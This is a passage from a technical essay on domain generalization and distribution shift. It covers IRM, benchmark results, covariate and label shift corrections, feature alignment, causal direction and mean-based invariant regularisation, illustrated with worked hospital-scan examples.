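Two training environments are enough for the digits because colour is the only unstable feature. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies what happens when there are more unstable features. In its model, the label shifts the average of every feature by an amount that is fixed for stable features and varies between environments for unstable ones. The algorithm observes a transformation of all the features together. If that transformation is linear, the solution to IRM is the best predictor from stable features if and only if there are more training environments than unstable features.

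For example, suppose two measurements on a breast scan depend on the scanner. For malignant masses, the measurements average 3 and 1 at one hospital and 1 and 3 at another. For benign masses, the averages have the opposite signs. Each measurement has independent noise with variance 1. Each measurement is unstable, but their sum averages 4 for malignant masses and −4 for benign ones at both hospitals. The best classifier on the sum is therefore the same at both, so the sum satisfies IRM's constraint. It also lowers the training risk, so IRM uses it. At a third hospital, where the malignant averages are −3 and 1, the sum averages −2, and the classifier based on it labels most malignant masses as benign. Labels from that hospital during training would have prevented this, because no combination of the two measurements is stable across all three.

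Rosenfeld and colleagues expect images to have many more unstable dimensions than there are training environments. Arjovsky's earlier guarantee is even more demanding. For d inputs and a representation with r dimensions, it requires more than d − r + d/r sufficiently varied environments, or more than 100 if d = 100 and r = 10.

If the transformation is not linear, having enough environments no longer helps. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only stable features on inputs resembling the training data and all features everywhere else. Nearly all training inputs are of the first kind, so the IRM penalty is close to zero. In a sufficiently different environment, nearly all inputs are of the second kind, and the predictor behaves like one trained on pooled data. If the unstable features have also reversed strongly enough, it gets almost every prediction wrong. The variance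 penalty of REx does not rule out this predictor either.

This proves that such a predictor exists and scores well on the objective, but training may not find it. Arjovsky's network did learn to mostly ignore colour. However, the penalty gives no protection in regions without training data, where protection against distribution shift matters most. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that if the training environments did cover all the possibilities, pooling or group DRO should do just as well.

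### Results on benchmarks

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested whether specialised methods beat pooling under the same conditions. It compared nine methods, including pooling, IRM and group DRO but not REx, on seven image data sets, holding out each environment in turn for testing. Each method had 20 random attempts at tuning, and the study trained 45,900 networks. No method improved on pooling's average accuracy by more than one percentage point.

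The results for the coloured digits also depend heavily on the labels used for tuning (choosing settings such as the penalty weight λ). Each environment is hidden in turn, and the table gives the average accuracy in the hidden one.

| Data used for tuning | Pooling, all seven sets | IRM, all seven sets | Pooling, coloured digits | IRM, coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back images from the training environments | 67.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
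| Each training environment held out in turn | 63.8% | 62.9% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Labelled images from the test environment | 68.9% | 69.2% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

On the digits, IRM has a clear advantage only in the bottom row. When the training environments are the two where colour is reliable, following colour also gives the highest accuracy on images held back from them, so ordinary tuning favours settings that leave colour in use. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reject tuning on the test environment as a way to compare methods, because a real user would not have its labels. They conclude that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings.

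These methods may have little to correct in the data sets other than the coloured digits. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz observe that in those data sets P(y | x) probably stays the same when the environment changes, as in covariate shift. Arjovsky calls such problems realisable, and pooling the data from all environments would solve them given overlapping inputs, unlimited data and a large enough network. He argues that invariance could still help with finite data, because networks tend to learn simple cues such as grass before complicated ones such as the shape of a cow.

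Later work has mostly upheld the 2020 result. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) lists several studies in which pooling was hard to beat, including a 2025 study reporting that ERM++, a better-tuned version, outperformed all recent methods on the same benchmark. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) still describes the result as pivotal and cites it as the reason for a similar comparison on data that combine several types of input.

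Some of the agreement arises because papers reuse the same numbers. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) reports 85.5% for pooling on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, against 84.4% for group DRO and 83.5% for IRM, but it takes these figures from earlier papers. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) adds new results by rerunning two of the methods, pooling and CORAL. CORAL makes the means and covariances of the features match across environments. On Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from different camera locations, the published averages are 46.1% for pooling and 47.6% for CORAL, while the new runs gave 49.0% for pooling and 41.6% for CORAL. CORAL's published lead of 1.5 points became a deficit of 7.4 points, so small differences in such tables are weak evidence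 about which method is better.

By contrast, *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports that its new method ranked first or second on real image datasets. But it used validation data from the test environment to choose the method's settings, and it found no significant improvement on synthetic datasets, which include the coloured digits.

The benchmarks may also be too easy for current models. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) found that the environments within standard benchmarks are not well separated. CLIP, a model pretrained on a very large collection of captioned images, does well on these benchmarks without further training, possibly because similar images were in its training data. High scores on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that a model can handle an unfamiliar environment, however it was trained.

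Theory supports using labels from several environments more strongly than benchmark results do. Holding out one PACS environment for testing leaves only three labelled environments for training, probably far fewer than Rosenfeld and colleagues' condition would require for photographs. Unlabelled environments are cheaper to collect in large numbers, and an algorithm may be able to estimate the directions in which inputs vary across them.

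### What each kind of data reveals

| Data available | What unlimited data would determine | In the coloured digits | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| One labelled environment | P(x, y) in that environment | Shape is right 75% of the time and colour 90% | Which relation will change elsewhere |
| Several labelled environments | How P(x, y) differs between them | Shape stays at 75%; colour falls from 90% to 80% | Whether shape will stay stable in a new environment |
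| Several unlabelled environments | How P(x) differs between them | Agreement falls from 70% to 65% | Whether shape, colour or both changed |
| Unlabelled target inputs | P(x) at the target | Agreement is 30% | Which feature reversed, unless an assumption fixes one of them |

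## Choosing what to assume stays fixed

With only one labelled source, there are no labels from a second environment to compare with, so the model builder must decide in advance what the two environments have in common. The quantity assumed to stay fixed is usually P(y | x), P(x | y) or the distribution of some transformed version of the inputs. Each assumption leads to a different method, and two methods can give different answers from the same data.

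### One data set, two answers

At a source hospital, half of all masses are malignant. Radiologists record whether each mass has an irregular shape (x = 1) or a regular one (x = 0). The shape is irregular in 90% of malignant masses and 30% of benign ones. A simple classifier calls a mass malignant if it is irregular. It correctly classifies 90% of malignant masses and 70% of benign ones, so its accuracy is 80%. A target hospital has no diagnoses, but 78% of its masses are irregular, compared with 60% at the source.

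Suppose the target hospital simply treats more cancer, and each kind of mass looks the same as at the source. This is label shift. If π is the malignant share at the target, then

0.9π + 0.3(1 − π) = 0.78,

so π = 0.8. The classifier's accuracy there is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 86%.

Now suppose local doctors send patients to the target hospital because a first scan showed an irregular mass. This selection depends only on x, so P(y | x) is the same as at the source, and the shift is a covariate shift. Of every 100 source masses, 45 are irregular and malignant and 15 are irregular and benign, so an irregular mass is malignant with probability 75%. For a regular mass, the probability is 5/40, or 12.5%. The malignant share at the target is therefore 0.78 × 0.75 + 0.22 × 0.125 = 61.25%, and the accuracy is 0.78 × 0.75 + 0.22 × 0.875 = 77.75%.

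| | Source | Target under label shift | Target under covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masses that are irregular | 60% | 78% | 78% |
| Masses that are malignant | 50% | 80% | 61.25% |
| Irregular masses that are malignant | 75% | 92.3% | 75% |
| Regular masses that are malignant | 12.5% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Accuracy of the classifier | 80% | 86% | 77.75% |

The classifier performs better at the new hospital under one assumption and worse under the other. More scans would only make the 78% estimate more precise. The likelier diagnosis for each mass is the same in both columns, but the right treatment may differ. If the hospital does a biopsy whenever the chance of malignancy exceeds 20%, regular masses need one under label shift but not under covariate shift.

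### Covariate shift and importance weights

If P(y | x) is the same in both environments, the target distribution differs from the source distribution only by the factor

w(x) = P_t(x) / P_s(x),

where the subscripts stand for target and source. This factor is the importance weight of x. Multiplying each source case's loss by its weight turns a source average into a target average:

R^t(f) = E_s[w(x) ℓ(f(x), y)].

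In the example, w(1) = 0.78/0.6 = 1.3 and w(0) = 0.22/0.4 = 0.55. Correctly classified irregular masses make up 45% of source cases, and correctly classified regular ones make up 35%. The weighted sum, 1.3 × 45% + 0.55 × 35%, is again 77.75%.

The method needs labelled source cases and unlabelled target inputs. Nobody can tabulate P(x) for images, so the weights have to be estimated. A common way is to train a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, using equal numbers of each. If this classifier gives an input probability p of coming from the target, the input's weight is p/(1 − p). The algorithm then trains the predictor on the weighted loss.

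Weights are defined only where the source has inputs. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) requires the source density to be at least some ε > 0 wherever target inputs occur, and notes that the estimates vary a lot from sample to sample if ε is small. Suppose one source scan in 1,000 shows an implant, but half of the target scans do. Each source scan with an implant has a weight of 500, and a sample of 1,000 source scans contains about one of them. Half of the estimated target error then depends on a single diagnosis. A common rule of thumb divides the sample size by the average squared weight, which gives an effective sample size of about four. Very large weights are therefore the main sign that the estimate is unreliable.

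Even with good overlap, weighting may be unnecessary. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) summarises Shimodaira's 2000 result that weighting matters when the model is misspecified, meaning that no predictor in its class matches the true relation. Suppose the truth is y = x², the only inputs are 1 and 2, and the model is a line through the origin, y = ax. In the source data 80% of inputs are 1, and in the target data 80% are 2. Least squares on the source gives a = 1.5, with an average squared error of 0.85 on the target. Weighting the 1s by 0.25 and the 2s by 4 gives a ≈ 1.94 and reduces the error to 0.19. If the model were y = ax², which includes the true relation, both fits would give a = 1.

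Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove a stronger statement for a large class of models with finitely many parameters. If the true relation is in the class, ordinary maximum likelihood on the source labels, without any target inputs, is as good in the worst case as any algorithm can be, up to a constant factor. Its excess loss at the target shrinks in proportion to

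Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n,

where n is the number of source labels and the matrices I_S and I_T (the Fisher information) measure how tightly source and target inputs would pin down the parameters. For y = ax plus noise of fixed variance, the trace is the average of x² at the target divided by its average at the source. Target inputs twice as large therefore require four times as many source labels. The result doesn't require the weights to be bounded, because a correct formula carries over to inputs that the source rarely or never contained.

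Gogolashvili and colleagues show that misspecification also matters for kernel ridge regression, whose predictors can range from straight lines to very irregular curves. As the data grow, the fitted function approaches the best available approximation under the weights used in training, so unweighted training ends up with the best approximation for the source. They also prove that a well-chosen cap on large weights can speed up convergence. They argue that large models need weighting less because they come closer to containing the true function.

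Importance weighting can lose its effect in deep networks. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) trained several kinds of network with weight ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights had a clear effect early in training, but after enough training most of the networks became indistinguishable from unweighted ones. A penalty on large parameters (L2 regularisation) restored part of the effect, while dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the work on a small scale, using two-dimensional toy data and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of objects and animals, and found consistent results. The likely reason is the one that made group DRO resemble pooling: if a network fits every training example, the loss is close to zero under any weights.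 Such a network can still be wrong at the target because it has memorised the source, so the weights' lack of effect does not mean they are unnecessary.

### Label shift and the confusion matrix

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, extend the calculation that gave 80% to any classifier and any number of classes. If P(x | y) is the same in both environments, so is the rate at which a fixed classifier gives each prediction within each class. For every possible prediction i,

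P_t(ŷ = i) = Σ P_s(ŷ = i, y = j) w_j, summed over the classes j,

where ŷ is the prediction and w_j = P_t(y = j)/P_s(y = j). The left side comes from running the classifier on unlabelled target inputs. The source probabilities on the right form the classifier's confusion matrix, which the algorithm estimates from labelled source cases. The hospital example gives two equations:

0.78 = 0.45w₁ + 0.15w₀
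0.22 = 0.05w₁ + 0.35w₀

The solution is w₁ = 1.6 and w₀ = 0.4, so malignancy rises from 50% to 80%.

The classifier does not have to be accurate. Lipton and colleagues imagine a pneumonia detector that flags 0.1% of patients in August, matching the true rate, and 5% in January. Suppose it catches only 60% of pneumonia cases and wrongly flags 0.04% of other patients. If π is the true January rate, then 0.6π + 0.0004(1 − π) = 0.05, so π is about 8.3%, well above the 5% flagged.

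The full algorithm splits the labelled data in two, trains a classifier on one half and estimates its confusion matrix on the other. If the matrix is too close to singular (a singular matrix gives equations with no unique solution), the algorithm leaves all the weights at 1. Otherwise it solves for the weights, replaces negative ones with zero and retrains the classifier on the weighted loss. The source data must also contain every class that appears in the target data.

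A classifier that barely separates the classes makes the estimate unstable. With two classes the malignant share is

(share called malignant at the target − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate).

In the hospital example the denominator is 0.6, so 1,000 target scans give a standard error of about 2 percentage points, ignoring errors in the source rates. If the classifier called 35% of malignant masses and 30% of benign ones malignant, the denominator would be 0.05 and the standard error about 30 points. Lipton and colleagues' bound on the squared error has the same form for many classes, growing with the inverse square of the matrix's smallest eigenvalue.

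*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes an older alternative that uses the EM (expectation-maximisation) algorithm. It computes each target case's probability of malignancy from the source frequencies, takes the average as the new malignant share, and repeats the calculation with that share. In the hospital example, the first pass gives 61.25%, the covariate-shift answer, because it applies the source's P(y | x) unchanged. The next passes give 68.5% and 72.8%, and the sequence converges to 80%. This method treats the classifier's outputs as true probabilities, so unlike the confusion-matrix method, it depends on those outputs being accurate as probabilities.

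One can also use the weights without retraining, by multiplying each predicted probability by the weight of its class and rescaling. For a regular mass, 0.125 × 1.6 = 0.2 and 0.875 × 0.4 = 0.35, so the probability of malignancy rises from 12.5% to 0.2/0.55, or 36.4%. Because this correction is made after training, it still changes the predictions of a network that has memorised its training data, but it requires the original probabilities to be accurate.

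Label shift restricts which target inputs are possible, so unlabelled data can sometimes refute it. If 95% of target masses were irregular, the formula would give an impossible malignant share of 108%. More detailed inputs allow a finer check, for example if radiologists divide irregular masses into moderate and severe. Say the shares of regular, moderate and severe are 10%, 30% and 60% for malignant masses and 70%, 20% and 10% for benign ones. With 80% malignancy, label shift implies target shares of 22%, 28% and 50%. If the target's shares were instead 22%, 48% and 30%, no mixture of the two classes could produce them. The share of irregular masses alone wouldn't reveal this, because it would still be 78%. Lipton and colleagues propose a general version of this check, which reweights the source inputs and uses a statistical test to compare them with the target inputs.

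Passing this check does not establish label shift, because covariate shift is compatible with any target inputs that the source covers. A close match across hundreds of measurements would still be some evidence for label shift, because few of the ways inputs can change under covariate shift would look exactly like a new mixture of the source classes.

Lipton and colleagues report accurate estimates and better predictions on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. However, they created the shifts by resampling the classes, which guaranteed that the label shift assumption held. The experiments support the estimator but provide no evidence on how often real shifts fit the assumption.

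### Aligning the features

Both kinds of weighting fail if target inputs lie outside the range of the source. Feature alignment tries to remove the difference by learning a representation Φ in which the two sets of inputs look alike, together with a classifier f on top of it. Johansson and colleagues write the usual objective as

R^s(f∘Φ) + α d(P_s(Φ(x)), P_t(Φ(x))),

where d is a distance between distributions and α sets its importance. Some methods measure d by training a second network to tell source from target, and others compare averages of many functions of the features. The data requirement is the same as for covariate shift. The justification is the error bound that Ben-David and colleagues cite. Alignment reduces two of its terms, the source error and the distance, but Johansson and colleagues point out that it can increase the third, the unobservable error of the best joint hypothesis.

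The method can match the wrong classes when label frequencies differ. Suppose 70% of source masses are benign and 30% malignant, while the target has the opposite proportions. The target's scanner also produces darker images, so a flexible network can process them differently from source images. If the network maps each target class onto the matching source class, the malignant cluster contains 30% of source features and 70% of target features, and the distance between the two distributions is large. If it swaps the target classes, both distributions have 70% of their features in the benign cluster and 30% in the malignant cluster, and the distance is zero. Source error is zero either way, so the swap has the lower objective even though it gets every target diagnosis wrong.

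Even without a swap, exact alignment causes errors when the proportion of malignant masses differs between source and target. If half of source masses and 80% of target masses are malignant, a classifier that is perfect on the source labels half of the source masses malignant. Because alignment makes the feature distributions identical, the classifier also labels half of the target masses malignant, so at least 30% of its target predictions are wrong.

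Equal label frequencies are not enough to prevent failure. Even if the classes in the outline and brightness worlds were equally common at both hospitals, alignment would give no basis for choosing between the two features. Johansson and colleagues use a continuous version of this case to show that alignment can fail even when a perfect invariant representation exists.

Alignment can also discard useful information when source and target overlap. In the first example, 60% of source masses and 78% of target masses are irregular, so the only function of x with the same distribution at both hospitals is a constant. A fully aligned classifier would therefore have to ignore shape. If it called every mass malignant, its target accuracy would be 80% under label shift and 61.25% under covariate shift, compared with 86% and 77.75% for the unaligned classifier. Johansson and colleagues suggest penalising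 only a lack of source coverage, because a difference in frequency is harmless where the source has enough data.

Covariate shift in the inputs also does not guarantee covariate shift in the features. Suppose Φ maps two kinds of scan to the same feature value, and the first kind has a 90% chance of malignancy while the second has a 10% chance. If the two kinds are equally common in the source domain, a scan with that feature value has a 50% chance of malignancy. If the first kind is four times as common as the second in the target domain, the chance there is 74%.

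A rise in source error as α increases suggests that alignment is removing information about the label. In the swapped example, though, source error and distance both fall to zero. Ha and Chen (2025), in *When few labeled target data suffice*, note that there is no straightforward way to detect such a failure without target labels.

### Whether P(x) contains information about P(y | x)

Schölkopf and colleagues assume that causes and mechanisms are independent, which gives a reason to prefer one method over another. If x causes y, P(x) describes the causes and P(y | x) the mechanism, so P(x) contains no information about P(y | x). Semi-supervised learning adds unlabelled inputs from the same distribution to a labelled sample. These inputs can only improve the estimate of P(x), so they do not help to estimate P(y | x), however many there are.

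If y causes x, the independent parts are P(y) and P(x | y). The other two distributions are built from them:

P(x) = Σ P(y) P(x | y), summed over y, and P(y | x) = P(x | y) P(y) / P(x).

Since P(x) and P(y | x) both depend on the same two parts, one can contain information about the other. In the earlier scanner example, brightness averages 100 for benign masses and 120 for malignant ones. If the spread is small, a histogram of unlabelled scans has two humps, and a good cut-off lies in the valley between them. If x is instead exposure to a pollutant and y is the disease it causes, a histogram of x may also have two humps, one for the city and one for the countryside, but we have no reason to think that the risk of disease changes sharply between them. Schölkopf and colleagues observe that the standard assumptions of semi-supervised learning, such as that points in one cluster share a label,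 link P(x) to P(y | x) as in the scanner example.

Their paper states a hypothesis but proves no theorems. In *On causality in domain adaptation and semi-supervised learning*, Wu, Gong and colleagues (2022) later used information theory to derive the rates at which excess risk shrinks. Excess risk is the extra loss compared with a predictor that has the true target distribution. When the loss is −log(probability given to the true label), excess risk equals the information that the unknown parameters would still add about a new label, given the training data and the new input. The table shows the rates, up to constant factors, for m labelled source cases and n unlabelled target inputs. Here k is the number of possible inputs and k′ the number of possible labels, with one parameter for each.

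| Causal direction | What changes at the target | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| x causes y | Nothing, or only P(x) | k/m |
| x causes y | P(y \| x) | Does not shrink to zero |
| y causes x | Nothing | (k′ + 1)/(m + n) |
| y causes x | Only P(y) | 1/n + k′/(m + n) |
| y causes x | Only P(x \| y) | k′/n + 1/(m + n) |
| y causes x | Both | (k′ + 1)/n |

When x causes y, n does not appear in the rate, so a million extra scans would not change it. When y causes x, unlabelled inputs always help. In the bottom row, they even appear to suffice without any source labels. This is consistent with the two-worlds argument because Wu and colleagues assume that the form of each distribution is known and that P(x) determines its parameters. They call the second assumption strong and note that Bernoulli mixtures, in which x is binary, violate it. The first hospital example is such a mixture. If the irregular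 shares of both classes can change along with π, the single number 78% cannot determine all three unknowns. Mixtures of bell curves do satisfy the condition, but only up to swapping the labels. The scans can reveal two humps, but other information is needed to tell which one is malignant.

Schölkopf and colleagues' empirical support comes from reanalysing three earlier studies. In the first, semi-supervised methods helped on most of the data sets that were anti-causal or confounded (meaning that a hidden factor influences both input and label), but did not significantly help on the only causal one. The second study applied self-training, in which a classifier learns from its own pseudo-labels, to 26 data sets. Self-training reduced errors on several anti-causal or confounded sets but did not significantly reduce them on the three causal ones. In the third study, on regression, unlabelled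 data reduced the error on all seven anti-causal sets (p = 0.0156) and usually made little difference on nine causal ones (p = 0.65).

This evidence points in the predicted direction, but there is little of it. The first two comparisons include four causal data sets between them, too few for a non-significant result to show that there is no effect. With seven data sets, the test cannot produce a two-sided p-value below 0.0156, so the result is as strong as it could be, but seven is still a small number. Schölkopf and colleagues also describe their sorting of the classification data sets into causal and anti-causal as subjective.

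The argument itself is open to two objections. First, the direction of causation is often impossible to determine from the data. Ha and Chen show that an ordinary linear regression with bell-curve inputs and noise has an exact anti-causal equivalent in any single environment. Second, Lipton and colleagues note that neither covariate shift nor label shift holds if an unobserved variable affects both x and y. Age could be such a variable in the hospital example, because older patients have more cancer and their breast tissue also looks different on a scan.

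Unlabelled inputs can be useful even when P(x) contains no information about P(y | x). If the model is misspecified, target inputs show where accuracy matters most, and importance weighting uses this information. The k/m rate does not reflect this benefit because its derivation assumes that the model class contains the truth, and Ge and colleagues found weighting unnecessary in that setting.

Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018) argue in *Generalization in anti-causal learning* that the advantage reverses for inputs beyond the training range. A causal mechanism may apply to any cause, so a model that has identified it can plausibly extrapolate. Its inverse may be unstable, so that a small disturbance in the effect produces a large error in the inferred cause. The inverse can also be much harder to compute, as factoring the product of two primes is harder than multiplying them. They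 propose learning the causal process and searching for a cause that reproduces the observed effect, as one might render images of many objects until one matches a photograph. If they are right, unlabelled data help most when predicting causes from effects, which is also where extrapolation is least reliable.

### A procedure for choosing

A sensible first question is how the two environments came to differ. Knowing the causal direction is not enough to answer it. Tumours affect scans and not the reverse, yet selecting patients by their scans produced covariate shift in the first example. Label shift is plausible if a disease has become more common, or if someone built a training set with equal numbers of each class, which Lipton and colleagues say is common in computer vision. A new scanner fits neither covariate shift nor label shift. In that case, alignment is reasonable only if the classes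 are about equally common at both hospitals and there is some reason to expect each class to line up with the same class at the other hospital.

| What someone knows about the domain | Assumption it supports | Warning signs without target labels | What remains untestable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection depended only on x, or x causes y and only the causes changed | Covariate shift | Very large weights; target inputs unlike any source input | Whether P(y \| x) stayed the same |
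| y causes x through a stable process and only class frequencies changed | Label shift | Nearly singular confusion matrix; impossible frequencies; reweighted source inputs that do not match the target | Whether a covariate shift produced the same inputs |
| The environment altered the inputs, but class frequencies and some informative feature stayed the same | Alignment | Source error rising with α | Whether matched clusters have the same label |
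| A hidden factor affects x and y, or the criteria for diagnosis changed | None of these | Possibly none | How P(y \| x) changed |

If more than one assumption remains plausible, it is worth computing the answer under each. In the first example both give the same diagnoses, so a hospital that needs only the likelier diagnosis can go ahead. A hospital that needs the malignant share, the accuracy or a 20% threshold for biopsies should obtain some target labels first, because the two assumptions give different answers. Among 100 randomly chosen masses, about 80 would be malignant under label shift and about 61 under covariate shift, with a standard deviation of four or five, so labelling 100 masses would usually be enough to choose between the assumptions. Ha and Chen develop the same idea for linear anti-causal models. They prepare a predictor under each candidate assumption, adjust each with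 a few target labels, and choose among them on a small labelled validation set. The number of labels needed for this choice grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

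## Finding the directions of change from unlabelled environments

With one source and one target, the researcher has to assume which part of the distribution stayed fixed. Given unlabelled scans from many hospitals, an algorithm can learn which measurements vary between hospitals and by how much, even if only one or two hospitals have supplied diagnoses. To improve its predictions, it still needs an assumption about how that variation relates to the diagnosis.

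### A disturbance that does not reach the label

Saengkyongam and colleagues assume that the movement has nothing to do with the label. Their full model adds a hidden factor u to the diagram y → x ← e:

y = g(u, noise)

x = f(y, u, noise) + ε_e

The hidden factor, such as a patient's age, may influence both the label and the inputs. The last term, ε_e, is the environment's disturbance, which can have any distribution but must be independent of y, u and the noise. The functions f and g are the same in every environment, and their outputs average zero. An environment can therefore shift the inputs or make them noisier, but it cannot make the disease more common. The model suits only anti-causal prediction, because if x caused y, a disturbance to x would also affect y.

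Take a linear predictor b·x, where b is a list of weights. Its expected squared error in environment e splits into two parts:

R^e(b) = R₀(b) + E[(b·ε_e)²].

R₀ is the same in every environment and is the only part that involves the label. The other part measures how far the disturbance moves the prediction. There is no cross term, because the disturbance is independent of everything else and everything else has mean zero. Since f has mean zero, the mean input in an environment equals the mean disturbance there, so unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate how the mean disturbance varies across environments.

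Mean-based invariant regularisation, or MIR, uses this to choose the weights. It minimises

E[(y − b·x)²] + γ × (variance of b·m_e across environments),

where m_e is the mean input in environment e. The labelled environments supply the squared error, and all the training environments supply the variance. The number γ sets how heavily the method penalises predictions whose average changes between environments. The solution has a closed form:

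b = (E[xxᵀ] + γH)⁻¹ E[xy],

where H is the covariance matrix of the environment means. With γ = 0 this is ordinary least squares.

### A worked example

Let y have mean 0 and variance 1, and let

x₁ = y + noise (variance 0.5) + shift, x₂ = y + noise (variance 1).

Inputs come from three environments. The mean of x₁ is −3 in the first, 0 in the second and 3 in the third, while the mean of x₂ is 0 in all three. Only the second environment has labels.

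Least squares on the labelled data gives weights of 0.5 and 0.25, with the larger weight on x₁ because it is the more accurate measurement in that environment. The mean squared error there is 0.25. In a new environment where x₁ shifts by 6, every prediction moves by 0.5 × 6 = 3, so the error rises to 0.25 + 3² = 9.25.

The means of x₁ have variance (9 + 0 + 9)/3 = 6, and those of x₂ have variance 0. With γ = 10, MIR therefore adds 60 to the entry for x₁ in the matrix:

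E[xxᵀ] + γH = [61.5, 1; 1, 2], E[xy] = (1, 1).

The solution is b = (1/122, 60.5/122), or about (0.008, 0.496). This predictor puts almost no weight on x₁, and its error is about 0.49 both before and after the shift.

| γ | Weight on x₁ | Weight on x₂ | Error at home | Error if x₁ shifts by 6 | Largest steady shift in the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 9.25 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.313 | 0.344 | 0.29 | 3.80 | 0.8 |
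| 1 | 0.071 | 0.464 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 0.008 | 0.496 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 7.7 |

### What γ controls

The last column comes from a theorem. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that the MIR weights have the lowest possible worst-case risk over a particular set of environments, and γ sets the size of that set. An environment belongs to it if

E[ε_e ε_eᵀ] = (the average of this matrix over the labelled environments) + A, with 0 ⪯ A ⪯ γH.

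The condition on A means that, for any weights b, the extra average squared movement of the prediction is at least zero and at most γ times the variance of b·m_e. The worst environment in the set has A = γH, which adds the MIR penalty to the labelled error. The training objective therefore equals the worst-case risk for every b, and the same weights minimise both. In the example, γH allows x₁ an average squared shift of up to 60, or a constant shift of up to √60, about 7.7.

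However, MIR with γ = 10 is less accurate than least squares if the target shift in x₁ is smaller than about 1, and its error is nearly twice as large on the training distribution. The best γ depends on how far the target will shift. The unlabelled environments provide a unit for measuring that shift but do not determine its size.

The guarantee also covers only directions in which the training environments varied. If x₂ shifts by 6 at the target and x₁ does not change, the MIR predictor has an error of about 9.3, against 2.5 for least squares, because MIR put nearly all its weight on the feature that had seemed stable in training. The means of p environments can vary in at most p − 1 directions, so the 42 hospitals in the earlier example could reveal at most 41. Rosenfeld and colleagues' result for labelled environments depended similarly on the number of environments, but here most of the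 environments need no labels.

Each environment must also contain enough inputs to estimate its mean. With only ten cases per environment and γ = 10, chance variation in the means of x₂ would raise its entry in the matrix from 2 to about 3.3. MIR would then penalise x₂ as if it shifted between environments, even though its true mean is the same in all of them.

### The light tunnel

Saengkyongam and colleagues tested MIR on the light tunnel, a physical apparatus in which light from red, green and blue sources reaches several sensors. The task is to infer the brightness setting of one colour from three infrared and three visible-light readings. The prediction is anti-causal because brightness causes the readings.

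The environments differ in the brightness of another colour. For each pair of colours, the experimenters divided the data into six equal-width bands of that other colour's brightness and treated each band as an environment. They held out each band in turn, gave the algorithms labels from three, four or five of the remaining five, and let MIR use unlabelled readings from all five. With three or four labelled environments, they repeated the test for 20 random choices of labelled environments.

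Across all six colour pairs, MIR's error was lower than or similar to that of pooled ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights), group DRO and anchor regression (which also penalises sensitivity to the environment). Its advantage was largest with three labelled environments. When all five environments have labels, labelled data alone can reveal much of the same variation.

The experiment shows that the penalty works on real measurements when the model fits. The experimenters made sure it fits by using bands that differ mainly in the means of the readings and by not altering the outcome along with the other colour. Four of the six bands lie between other bands, so holding one of them out tests interpolation more than extrapolation.

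Choosing γ was harder. The practical version of MIR held out each labelled environment in turn and picked the value with the lowest average error. An "oracle" version, which picked γ using labels from the test environment, often performed similarly but did better in some settings. The practical version also needs at least two labelled environments, so it could not have chosen γ in the worked example.

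### A sensor offset or a real change in the outcome

Now suppose that both features rise and fall together, with means of (−3, −3), (0, 0) and (3, 3) in the three unlabelled samples and the same variances and correlation in each. The sensors may share an offset that adds the same amount to both readings, or y itself may be higher in some environments, which also raises both features by the same amount. If y and the noise are normally distributed, the two explanations give identical input distributions, and no amount of unlabelled data can distinguish them.

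If the sensors have an offset, the weights should add up to zero so that the offset cancels. The prediction is then a multiple of x₁ − x₂, which doesn't depend on y, so the best such predictor always outputs zero. If y has really risen, the weights should instead add up to one, so that the prediction rises by the same amount. The most accurate weights with that sum are 2/3 and 1/3.

| Predictor | Weights | Error at home | Common offset of 6 | True rise of 6 in y |
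|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.5, 0.25 | 0.25 | 20.5 | 2.5 |
| MIR, γ = 10 | 0.011, 0.005 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 35.8 |
| Weights that add up to one | 0.667, 0.333 | 0.33 | 36.3 | 0.33 |

MIR always applies the offset explanation, because in its model environments do not affect y. If they do, MIR removes the signal as if it were a disturbance. This is another version of the two-worlds argument, and a handful of labels would again show which explanation is right. In the environment where both means are 3, y averages 0 under one explanation and 3 under the other, with a standard deviation of 1.

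The same problem arises in the medical data that Saengkyongam and colleagues used to infer stroke volume, the amount of blood the heart pumps with each beat, from the pressure waveform in an artery. Each patient is an environment. Patients differ in age, body composition and the stiffness of their blood vessels, all of which can affect both the waveform and the stroke volume. A patient whose average waveform is unusual may therefore have an unusual stroke volume too, which would violate the model's assumptions.

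The solution was to subtract each patient's average from both the waveform features and the stroke volume, so that the algorithm predicts only how stroke volume changes within a patient. This removes the ambiguous baseline from the problem without resolving the ambiguity. To recover absolute values, a clinician would have to add a baseline from a calibration procedure such as thermodilution, which measures blood flow from temperature changes. Centring a new patient's features also requires unlabelled data from that patient, so this is not quite prediction in an unseen environment.

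### When the spread changes

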